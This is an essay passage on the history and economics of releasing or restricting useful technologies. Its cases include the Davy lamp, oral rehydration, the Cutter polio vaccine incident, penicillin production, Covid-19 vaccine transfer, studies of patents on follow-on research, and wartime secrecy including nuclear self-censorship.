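The chemist Humphry Davy is an older example of an inventor who gave up a patent, and historians still disagree about whether the Davy lamp saved lives. Coal miners worked by candles and open lamps, which could ignite methane seeping from the coal. An explosion at Felling colliery, near Newcastle, killed 92 people in 1812. Three years later Davy found that a cylinder of fine wire gauze around a flame let air in but cooled the burning gas enough to stop the flame from spreading outside.

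John Buddle, a leading colliery manager, told Davy that a patent could earn him £5,000 to £10,000 a year. Davy refused to patent the lamp, and mines began using it in 1816. It was easy to copy, and colliery owners wanted it.

A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that explosions and other accidents had killed 447 people in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after. Owners had used the lamp to open seams that were too gassy to work by candlelight, and some relied on it instead of improving ventilation. The lamp was also dim, so miners sometimes took the gauze off to see better. The flame could also pass through the gauze in a strong draught or if the gauze had a small hole.

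The committee's totals do not prove that the lamp was useless. Deaths rose by 20%, but if coal production rose by more than that, deaths per ton fell. Early records of mining deaths are also incomplete. The lamp may have made each seam safer while encouraging owners to send men into more dangerous seams. In that case, part of its benefit went to the owners and their customers as extra coal.

### Oral rehydration

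Oral rehydration solution is a mixture of sugar, salts and clean water that replaces the fluid people lose through diarrhoea. It works because the gut absorbs sodium much better when glucose is present, and water follows the sodium. No patent restricted its use, the ingredients cost a few pence, and a parent could give it at home. Before it became available, patients with severe dehydration needed fluid through a vein, which required sterile supplies and trained staff.

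Doctors in Dhaka showed in 1968 that cholera patients who drank oral rehydration solution needed about 80% less intravenous fluid. Three years later, during Bangladesh's war of independence, Dilip Mahalanabis ran out of intravenous fluid at a refugee camp in India and had his staff hand out the solution instead. The share of patients who died fell from about 30% to under 4%, though conditions in the camp were too chaotic for a controlled trial.

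The World Health Organization and UNICEF adopted a standard recipe for oral rehydration solution in the 1970s. Yet in the early 1980s, when diarrhoea was killing more than four million young children a year, only a small percentage of children with diarrhoea received the solution. Even now, fewer than half receive it.

Part of the problem is that the solution prevents dehydration but does not stop the diarrhoea, so parents may think it has failed. Many doctors had trained with drips and regarded a drink as second best. Drug sellers could make more money from antibiotics, which do nothing for most cases.

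Bangladesh did better after the development organisation BRAC began teaching families at home in 1980. Its workers showed mothers how to mix a pinch of salt and a handful of unrefined sugar into half a litre of water, and their pay depended partly on how well the mothers remembered the lesson. At first many mothers learned the recipe but didn't use it. BRAC found that some of its workers didn't trust the solution either, so it retrained them and began explaining the treatment to men as well. It reached more than 12 million households over ten years, and Bangladesh now has one of the world's highest rates of use.

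Health workers can also misjudge what families want. In a recent experiment in India, actors visited clinics and pharmacies posing as fathers of children with diarrhoea. Staff were much more likely to recommend oral rehydration solution when the actor said he had used it before. Giving them free supplies made much less difference.

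## Know-how, manufacture and quality: polio vaccine, penicillin and Covid-19 vaccines

A parent can mix oral rehydration solution in a kitchen, but making a vaccine or an antibiotic takes a factory, trained staff and tests for dangerous flaws that can't be seen. Open release supplies only the instructions and the legal permission, two of the four things a controller can withhold.

Small error rates compound over the many steps of a manufacturing process. Suppose a process has 20 steps, and a batch is usable only if all of them go right. If each step goes right 99% of the time, 82% of batches are usable, but at 95% only 36% are. Two companies with the same recipe could therefore produce very different amounts of usable vaccine or drug, and the less skilled one would depend more on its tests to catch bad batches.

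### Salk and the sun

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. That evening the journalist Edward R. Murrow asked Salk on television who owned the patent. Salk replied that the people did, and added, "There is no patent. Could you patent the sun?"

Salk's remark made the lack of a patent sound like a moral choice, but lawyers for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that had organised the research, had already looked into getting one. Robert Cook-Deegan, a Duke University researcher quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Jonas Salk’s 100th birthday and the conquest of polio* (2014), says they concluded that the vaccine was too close to earlier work to qualify. Salk may still have disapproved of patenting it.

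The charity probably wanted a patent to keep companies from selling poor copies, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, which found no sign that the charity hoped to profit. The University of Toronto had likewise used its insulin patents to test every company's batches. The charity also had no investors to repay. Much of its money came from millions of small donations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *On Jonas Salk’s 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine* (2014).

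Money did more than the lack of a patent to get the polio vaccine made. In August 1954, eight months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the charity ordered up to about 27 million doses to keep five companies producing it.

### The Cutter incident

To make Salk's vaccine, a company grew live poliovirus and treated it with formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone but could still produce immunity. Salk's theory predicted how long this would take. If the treatment was incomplete, children would receive live poliovirus.

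Because of this risk, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory all had to test each lot of vaccine for the 1954 field trial. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and another two failed the manufacturers' own. The organisers delayed the trial by four weeks to investigate, then used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Eli Lilly and Parke Davis, to reduce variation.

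After the trial succeeded, the government licensed six companies and dropped the triple testing. It released most lots after reading the companies' own records, and the government's laboratory had finished its most sensitive test on only about half of them. The records also left out every lot a company had discarded. If a company made ten lots and discarded three because they contained live virus, the government would see seven clean records and no sign of the 30% failure rate.

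That failure rate would have been a warning, because tests can miss small amounts of virus. Suppose a lot contains an average of one live virus particle per litre. A test on half a litre will detect no virus 61% of the time. But if each dose is one millilitre, 100,000 doses from that lot will contain about 100 live particles.

On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a Chicago child had become paralysed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company. Five more reports followed the next day, and on 27 April the government asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. The government recommended suspending the whole programme on 7 May, after more than four million injections.

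The evidence against Cutter's vaccine was strong. In school clinics that used it, 35 children developed polio when about five would normally have done so. Paralysis usually began in the injected limb, as it did in monkeys that researchers had injected with live virus. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted the victims:

| | Polio cases | Paralysed | Died |
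|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in their communities | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| **Total** | **204** | **158** | **11** |

A later review, *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*, reports that 164 people were paralysed and 10 died. By Langmuir and colleagues' count, most of those who fell ill had never received the vaccine. They caught the virus from someone who had been vaccinated, so people could not fully protect themselves by refusing a badly made vaccine.

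The rate of cases varied greatly even among Cutter's lots. Investigators linked 98 cases to particular lots used in school clinics. Two lots that went largely to Idaho accounted for 67 of those cases but only 44,000 of the 309,000 injections. Their case rate was about 13 times that of the other lots, two of which caused no known cases.

Companies had often found live virus in vaccine after the formaldehyde treatment should have been complete. Sven Gard, a Swedish virologist, had warned that the treatment worked more slowly than Salk's theory predicted. Treanor's (2006) review of *The Cutter Incident*, Paul Offit's history of the disaster, lists manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process among several causes. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, though it had to pay damages.

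Experience probably helped the other manufacturers. Lilly and Parke Davis had worked with Salk since 1953, and the investigation found no unusual number of cases after their vaccine. But it found none after Pitman-Moore's vaccine either, which had not been used in the trial. Investigators suspected one lot from a fifth company, Wyeth, although repeated tests found no live virus in it.

The government then made its safety standards mandatory. Companies had to test for live virus at two critical stages and take samples in a uniform way. Government scientists began working inside the factories during production, and a new Division of Biologics Standards took over regulation. The Public Health Service also began tracking polio cases nationwide by vaccine lot. The new standards took effect on 13 May, and by late 1955 Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under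 them.

The hurried release may still have prevented more paralysis than it caused. In upstate New York that summer and autumn, four in every 100,000 vaccinated children aged 6 to 10 became paralysed, compared with 21 in 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the same difference applied to the first four million people vaccinated, the vaccine prevented roughly 680 cases of paralysis that season. This estimate is rough because the New York children were not randomly assigned to vaccination and many of those vaccinated had received two or more doses.

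A slower release would probably have been better still. Polio peaked in late summer, so a few more weeks of testing in April would have sacrificed little protection. The government relaxed its checks just as it went from two suppliers to six, but it could have licensed all six companies and kept the triple testing.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming described penicillin in 1929, but a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey first turned it into a usable drug, publishing the results in *The Lancet* in 1940 and 1941. Ernst Chain, the team's biochemist, wanted a patent. Edward Mellanby, who ran the Medical Research Council, and Henry Dale, who had helped set up Britain's insulin controls, told him that patenting it would be unethical. The council had not always objected to medical patents, since it had accepted Toronto's insulin patents in the 1920s.

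Oxford's method for making penicillin was now public, but nobody could produce the drug in large quantities. Barber (2024), in *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, reports that supplies were so scarce that doctors extracted penicillin from patients' urine and reused it. British factories were short of workers and materials and faced air raids.

In June 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley travelled to the United States to get help. *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts that Heatley suggested smearing the mould on their coats in case someone stole the vial. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer suggested feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch manufacture, and the yield rose greatly. A strain later found on a mouldy cantaloupe made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Heatley stayed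 in Peoria for six months, passing on skills in person much as visitors later did with the Canadian laser.

American companies already knew how to grow mould on a large scale. Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* explains. To make penicillin in large tanks, the companies had to keep the mould supplied with air and free of other microbes.

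After the United States entered the war, two federal agencies coordinated work on penicillin by more than twenty companies, along with universities and research foundations. *Alexander Fleming* credits an unprecedented exchange of technical information with speeding up production. The government made companies license their penicillin patents to it, which Barber compares to compulsory licensing. It also paid for some new factories and gave companies tax relief on others. Access to the production methods was restricted, because the companies shared them with each other but kept them secret from the rest of the world.

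| Year | American output, billions of units | Treatments at 1 million units each |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | about 6,800 | 6.8 million |

The last column is only illustrative, since doses varied widely. Output rose almost eightyfold in 1944, when the big tanks came into use. Companies had been sharing patents and methods before then, so legal permission can't explain the jump.

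Germany's experience shows that the published papers were of little use without a good strain and manufacturing experience. German scientists could read Oxford's results, and Fleming had sent a culture to a German colleague in the 1930s. *What's in a Name?* reports that German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in Paris for Fleming's strain during the war and received a strain that made no penicillin. Germany did not mass-produce the drug during the war, although bombing and shortages would have made that difficult anyway.

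British writers later complained that their country had given penicillin away and then had to pay Americans to use it. Moyer patented methods of growing the mould with corn steep liquor, and British companies paid American ones for help with tank production, but much of what they bought was know-how. An Oxford patent might have given Britain something to bargain with, but it would not have covered the methods that Americans developed later.

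India later obtained penicillin know-how from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose programme helped countries design factories, buy equipment and train staff. In 1951 India, WHO and UNICEF agreed to build a public factory at Pimpri, near Pune. Barber reports that by 1958 the factory was making 35 trillion units a year, enough for 70% of India's needs. This output was about five times what the United States had made in 1945.

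The factory had more trouble when it relied on a private partner. Its contract with the American company Merck for another antibiotic, streptomycin, required Merck to report any advances in production. Merck did not pass on an improved strain, arguing that it had bought the strain rather than developed it. Barber prefers public manufacturing, but the case illustrates how hard it is for any buyer of know-how to tell what the seller has left out.

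### Moderna's pledge and the South African hub

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a fragile molecule that carries instructions for making a viral protein. Tiny droplets of fat protect it and carry it into cells. In October 2020, two months before American regulators authorised the vaccine, Moderna (2020) promised that during the pandemic it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines for the disease. It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic.

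The pledge included no technical help, and MSF (Doctors Without Borders, 2020) objected the same day that the pledge would not ensure broad access. A carmaker could copy Volvo's seat belt by taking one apart, but a manufacturer can learn little about how to mass-produce a vaccine by examining a vial of it.

Moderna (2022) narrowed its promise in March 2022, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries but expected companies elsewhere to respect them. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech over their mRNA vaccine. A company that had built a factory relying on the first pledge could have needed a licence less than two years later.

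In June 2021, WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach others to make it. Public information and freedom from lawsuits were enough for Afrigen's scientists to make a small laboratory batch by early 2022, using Moderna's published mRNA sequence but no help from Moderna.

Larger-scale production took much longer. The hub completed its first transfer, to the South African vaccine company Biovac, in September 2024, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. Cullinan (2026), in *‘Failure was Never an Option’*, reports that Afrigen received certification in May 2026 to make products for early clinical trials, so after almost five years the hub was ready to supply trials but not the public. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) planned to help the programme's 15 partners work towards commercial production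 from 2026 to 2030.

We can't blame the whole delay on missing know-how, because demand for Covid-19 vaccines collapsed in 2022 and the programme turned to other diseases. Moderna had all the know-how and owned the patents, but in 2024 it shelved the factory it had announced in Kenya, which would have made up to 500 million doses a year, for lack of African orders.

The hub's partners also need governments to buy their products, which will probably cost more than those of established companies. Biovac's next factory, due by 2028, will begin with an older kind of product, an oral cholera vaccine, according to *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility* (Burger, 2026). Regular orders for ordinary vaccines would at least keep a factory's staff and equipment ready for the next pandemic.

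### AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute

AstraZeneca gave the Serum Institute of India the production process for the vaccine it was developing with Oxford University, as well as permission to use it. In June 2020 AstraZeneca agreed that Serum could make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. Serum began production before the trials had finished, and India authorised its version in January 2021. By November 2021, Serum had made more than a billion doses.

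Serum had advantages over Afrigen besides the owner's help. It was already the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses. AstraZeneca's vaccine used a harmless virus grown in cells, which suited Serum's experience better than mRNA would have.

A fairer comparison for Afrigen is Lonza, a Swiss company that Moderna hired in May 2020 to help make its vaccine. By early 2021, Lonza was making the vaccine's active ingredient in Switzerland. Lonza was a large, experienced and well-funded manufacturer, so Afrigen might have taken longer even with Moderna's engineers on site. But Lonza's speed suggests that the owner of an mRNA vaccine could have equipped another capable company within about a year.

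Even a successful transfer did not guarantee that doses would reach other countries. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, relied heavily on Serum. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports until the autumn. Transfer agreements can also restrict the recipient. According to Barber, an exclusive agreement with AstraZeneca prevented Brazil's state manufacturer from fully joining the mRNA programme.

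More factories also meant more chances for error. In early 2021 a Baltimore plant making both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of one with material from the other. Quality checks caught the mistake before anyone received those doses.

### Deaths that wider sharing could have prevented

In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated that sharing Covid-19 vaccines equally would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. They built a model of infection by age group in 152 countries and fitted it to estimates of actual infections and deaths. They then reran the model for 2021 as if every dose had gone into a common pool, with each country receiving doses in proportion to the number of eligible people it had left to vaccinate.

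In this scenario, deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries and rose by 22% in high-income ones, with a worldwide reduction of 13%. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The total supply of vaccine stayed the same.
- Every country could deliver its doses, and vaccinated its oldest people first.
- In every country, 90% of people over 60 and 80% of younger eligible people accepted vaccination.
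- All doses worked about as well as AstraZeneca's.
- Governments and the public behaved as they actually did, even where infections rose.

The assumptions about delivery and acceptance probably make the estimate too high, since many poor countries struggled with both. Assuming a fixed supply could make it too low if sharing would have encouraged companies to produce more.

If rich countries had also kept restrictions longer to make up for the doses they gave away, the worldwide death rate in the model would have fallen by 37%. Much of that extra benefit comes from assuming that new variants appear only after a certain number of infections, so with fewer infections the Delta variant never arises. But India had detected Delta by October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination, so the 1.3 million figure is more credible.

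Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated smaller gains from more modest changes. Meeting COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of people in the poorer countries it served would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and meeting WHO's target of 40% in every country about 599,000. These scenarios gave extra doses to countries that had missed the targets, without taking any from other countries.

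None of these figures measures the effect of patents or secrecy. Moore and colleagues modelled moving finished doses between countries, which governments could have done without changing any patent. Sharing know-how would have helped only after new factories started production.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing mattered. Watson and colleagues estimate that every 10,000 doses given in low-income countries prevented about 26 deaths. A new factory making 10 million doses a month from July 2021 would have supplied 60 million by the end of the year and, at that rate, prevented about 157,000 deaths. A factory starting in November would have supplied 20 million and prevented about 52,000. Both figures are probably too high, because later doses reached people who had already been infected.

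### What was in shortest supply

In April 1955, the main limit on polio vaccine was know-how. Six companies had permission and instructions, but neither they nor the government fully understood how to make the vaccine safe every time. Know-how was also the main limit on penicillin until about 1943. After that, output depended on how fast companies could build and run large tanks.

In early 2021, the immediate problem was a shortage of finished Covid-19 vaccines, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. For a new company that wanted to make an mRNA vaccine, the main obstacle was a lack of know-how, but by the time the South African hub had acquired that know-how, the main obstacle was finding buyers.

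Legal barriers do not seem to have been the main obstacle in any of these cases, but they had usually been removed already. Salk's vaccine had no patent, the American government made penicillin companies license their patents, and Moderna had promised not to sue. Companies able to copy a product might still have stayed out of the market if its owner could have sued them.

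## How secrecy and openness affect later inventions

American companies mass-produced penicillin in 1944 with a better strain of mould, a better food for it and large tanks, none of which existed when the Oxford team published its results. So a release decision affects both who can use the current version of a technology and follow-on invention, the later work that builds on it.

The forceps improved soon after they became public. The Chamberlens' blades curved around the baby's head but were otherwise straight. Within about twenty years of Edmund Chapman's book, André Levret in Paris and William Smellie in London had each added a second curve to match the mother's pelvis. The Chamberlens had used forceps for a century, but none of the instruments found under the floor at Woodham Mortimer has this second curve.

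An owner can restrict the use of a technology without restricting attempts to improve it. Myriad Genetics, an American company, held patents on two genes whose mutations can greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. It stopped other American laboratories from selling tests for these mutations and charged more than $3,000 for its own, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2013. Meanwhile, scientists published thousands of papers on the genes. Conversely, an owner can sell a product to everyone while keeping them from modifying it. A company does this when it offers hosted access to an AI model instead of releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change.

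Open access lets more people work on improvements, but developers may have funded the first version because they expected to exclude rivals. Suppose a new treatment saves 1,000 lives in its first year, and each year's improvements save another 50 lives in every later year. Suppose also that exclusive control would cut the improvements by a quarter.

| Release decision | Lives saved over 20 years |
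|---|---|
| Open, available now | 29,500 |
| Exclusive, available now | 27,125 |
| Open, available a year later | 27,550 |
| Open, available two years later | 25,650 |

If the treatment would have existed anyway, exclusive control results in 2,375 additional deaths. Exclusive control is still the worse choice if it brings the treatment forward by one year, but the better choice if it does so by two. The example leaves out patients who could not afford an exclusive seller's price.

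Economists know little about how much sooner inventions arrive because of exclusive rights. Williams (2017) reviewed the evidence on whether stronger patents encourage research and whether existing patents hinder follow-on invention, among other questions. Williams found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on whether longer or broader patents encourage research, according to a review on the legal scholars' website Jotwell. However, Williams also describes a study of cancer drugs whose results are consistent with patents influencing companies' choices about which research to fund.

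The evidence on later inventions is better, but it rarely covers effects on patients, and none of the researchers discussed below counted lives saved or lost. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) pointed out that researchers had mostly measured intermediate steps such as citations. A citation suggests that someone used earlier work, but many heavily cited papers never lead to a treatment.

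### Cornish pumping engines

James Watt patented a more efficient steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall were good customers because they had to pump out water constantly and ship in their coal from Wales. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged them a third of the value of the coal the engine saved. Watt and Boulton also restricted improvements by other inventors. Jonathan Hornblower had designed an engine that used the same steam twice, but the threat of a lawsuit discouraged mines from buying it.

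*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004), by Alessandro Nuvolari, describes what Cornish engineers did after the patent expired. From 1811 the mine manager Joel Lean published a monthly report on the design and performance of the county's engines. It gave each engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot with a bushel of coal. Engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them. Richard Trevithick built a very efficient high-pressure engine in 1812 and did not patent it, and few other Cornish engineers patented their improvements. Average duty rose from about 20 million in 1813 to about 54 million in 1840.

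The case of Watt's patent is weaker evidence against patents than it first appears. Engines hardly improved in the eleven years between the patent's end and Lean's first report, so legal permission alone was not enough to produce better engines. Lean's published figures may have led to the later improvement, but engineers with good engines also had more reason to report their results, which would inflate the average. George Selgin and John Turner argue in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011) that Watt did not hold back high-pressure steam. His patent covered engines that condensed their steam in a separate vessel, and a high-pressure engine did not need one.

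Investors and engineers in Cornwall also had unusual reasons to share information. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when one mine copied another's engine. Engineers used good performance figures to win their next contract. Where coal was cheap, mine owners had much less interest in efficiency. No otherwise identical district without a monthly report exists for comparison. Later researchers therefore looked for cases in which a rule opened some inventions but not similar ones.

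### Celera's genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. Anyone who wanted to use a gene that only Celera had sequenced had to accept the company's terms until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years.

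Academics could look at Celera's data for free but could not pass it on. Companies needed a licence for any commercial discovery. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the data would soon be free.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
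|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Share with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps are larger than Celera's effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, and scientists had already shown less interest in the genes left for Celera. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests fell by about 40%.

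Williams then compared Celera's genes only with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research gave no sign that one group was more promising. The number of papers on each group rose in the year its genes became free. The later group eventually attracted about as many papers a year as the earlier one, but scientists still knew less about what its genes did several years afterwards. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research. Across all these comparisons, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced research and product development by 20% to 30%.

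Williams suggests several reasons why Celera did not license every promising project and share the profits, as it could have in principle. Celera could not tell how much a test would cost another company to develop, so the two might not agree on a fair price. The other company also had to reveal its idea during negotiations, and Celera, which was developing its own products, could have copied it. Academics did not need a licence for ordinary research, but one scientist told Williams they were unsure whether Celera's terms allowed sharing the data with graduate students.

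Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes. If scientists chose an equally useful gene that was free to use, little was lost. Williams also counted the tests laboratories offered, but a test helps only if patients take it and doctors can act on the result.

Celera may even have done more good than harm. After Celera launched in 1998, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If they were right, research on the whole genome could start up to two years sooner, while only 6% of genes were ever subject to Celera's terms. Williams took Celera's entry as given, so the results suggest that a government could have gained by paying Celera to release its data, but they do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera.

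### Gene patents

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found no comparable effect from gene patents. They matched the exact gene sequences in American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison with other genes would make patents look better than they were. The same kind of comparison for Celera had the opposite bias and made its restrictions look worse.

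To avoid this problem, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences between examiners, some of whom approve applications much more readily than others. If applicants get a lenient or a strict examiner more or less by chance, the genes each kind handles should be equally promising. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research.

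The two gene studies can both be right, because they measured the effects of different restrictions. Under Celera's contracts, a laboratory had to agree to the terms before it could see a sequence, and could not share what it saw. A patent owner, by contrast, has to publish the sequence, so any scientist can read it and think about how to use it. The owner can sue people who use the invention, but may never learn about an experiment in a university laboratory, or may not want to stop it.

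The two studies also used different comparison groups. Since late 2000, the United States has published most patent applications after 18 months, including many that later fail. Scientists could usually read about a gene whether or not its patent application succeeded, so the study of gene patents mainly measured the effect of the right to exclude others. In the Celera study, the free genes also came with data that anyone could copy and pass on.

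Surveys by John Walsh and colleagues, which Williams cites, support this explanation, because they found that academic biomedical researchers did change their projects when they could not get materials, data or software. But nobody has applied both kinds of restriction to the same genes. Celera was also applying for patents, so scientists may have feared the patents as well as its contracts. An average effect near zero could also hide a few patents that did real harm.

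### Engineered mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries made with the mice.

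The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that removed most of these conditions. Academics could then use and improve on the mouse after completing a short form and paying a small fee for the mouse itself. DuPont kept its rights over commercial products, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used citations to measure the results, because scientists who experiment on an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. The study followed papers on 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice and compared them with papers on 2,041 other mice that the agreements did not cover. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. A university held a patent on the method of making them but did not enforce it.

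After a two-year gap to allow for new experiments and publication, yearly citations to the newly opened mice were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 22% in the first three years after the gap and 43% after that. Citations by senior scientists who had never used a given mouse rose by 38%. Citations by those who had rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of subjects.

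This pattern makes sense if obstacles to access deter people with untested ideas. A laboratory that already has the mouse and knows what to do with it will put up with some paperwork, but one that is only wondering whether the mouse might help will probably try something else. The owner can't easily solve this by licensing the best projects, because nobody yet knows which they are.

In the version of their paper published in 2016, Murray, Aghion and colleagues found no evidence that open access made scientists less willing to create new mice. Academics had other reasons to create them, including reputation and public grants, so a company that depends on patent income might respond differently.

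### Bell's patents and Germany's

Bell ran most of the American telephone system, and its laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% over the next five years. This amounted to about 1,000 extra citations, or one for every eight patents freed. The published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) describes the comparison group as closely matched patents from other owners.

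Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%, while large, old companies increased theirs by about 6%. A large company can often get a licence by offering its patents in exchange, but a start-up may have none to offer.

In telecommunications, which accounted for 42% of Bell's patents, the order had no detectable effect. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect other companies' telephones. A rival could now use Bell's patents for free to build a better telephone, but would have struggled to find a buyer. Outside telecommunications, Bell did not control the customers, and the settlement kept it from competing.

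Bell did less follow-on work, but the drop was smaller than the gains elsewhere. The government regulated Bell's profits as a monopoly, which probably limited the harm to the company. The settlement freed inventions that already existed, so we can't tell from it how much companies would invent if they expected to lose their patents. Watzinger and colleagues also note that a study of court cases by Galasso and Schankerman found a much larger rise of 50% after courts struck down patents. People tend to go to court over patents that block them, so the average patent probably blocks less.

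The United States had opened many more foreign patents after the First World War, when it confiscated German-owned patents and licensed many of the chemical ones to American companies. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), compared narrow fields of chemistry in which American companies received these licences with fields in which they did not. Their data covered almost 130,000 patents. American inventors patented about 20% more in the licensed fields than they would have without the licences.

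The increase took most of a decade to become clear. German patents often left out practical details, and American companies had little experience making dyes and drugs. DuPont hired chemists away from the German company Bayer. The delay suggests that a study covering only the first few years after a release could miss much of its effect.

In a later study, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser found that German inventors patented about 28% more in fields with compulsory licensing. New competition may have pushed them to improve their products. But confiscation in a world war was rare, and companies may not have expected it to happen again. Regular confiscation could discourage research much more.

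### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The orders stopped inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying for patents abroad, and the office put the applications on hold. Many concerned radar, electronics or synthetic materials. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

Daniel Gross, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), compared inventions under secrecy orders with others from the same period and similar fields. Fewer later inventions built on the secret ones, and owners of secret inventions had more trouble turning them into products. Under a secrecy order, other inventors could neither build on the work nor avoid repeating it, and the owner could not look for customers or partners. When an ordinary patent owner restricts an invention, rivals still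 know that it exists.

Officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military value, so the comparison is imperfect. Some secret inventions may have had few peacetime uses, or gone out of date before the secrecy orders ended. The government could also share them with its own contractors, and citations to published patents may not capture that sharing. Gross found that the orders largely kept the inventions out of public view.

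## Restricting useful technology to prevent misuse

American officials kept thousands of wartime inventions secret so that an enemy could not use them. Nobody had a comparable reason to hide forceps or seat belts, which are of little use to anyone who wants to hurt people. Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. Restricting one of these can prevent deaths from misuse, but it can also cause deaths by delaying the technology's benefits. Both numbers are hard to estimate, especially the deaths prevented, because an attack that never happened leaves no record.

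### Physicists and the chain reaction

In early 1939 physicists realised that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and that these could split other atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use this to build a bomb. He and several colleagues tried to persuade physicists everywhere to stop publishing on the subject.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, says that leading American and British physicists agreed to limit what they published. Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, apparently because an American journal had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The historian Spencer Weart finds that self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. APS News (2024) recounts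 that the editors of *Physical Review* held back papers during the war that might have helped Germany build a bomb.

The most valuable secret was probably a 1940 measurement at Columbia University, which showed that graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing them, as a reactor requires. The researchers withheld the result. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of classification which suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

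That may overstate the effect. Some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled their measurement, but officials thought pure graphite would cost too much. In 1942 Germany also decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. With the correct figure, Germany might have built a working reactor, but probably not a bomb before the war ended.

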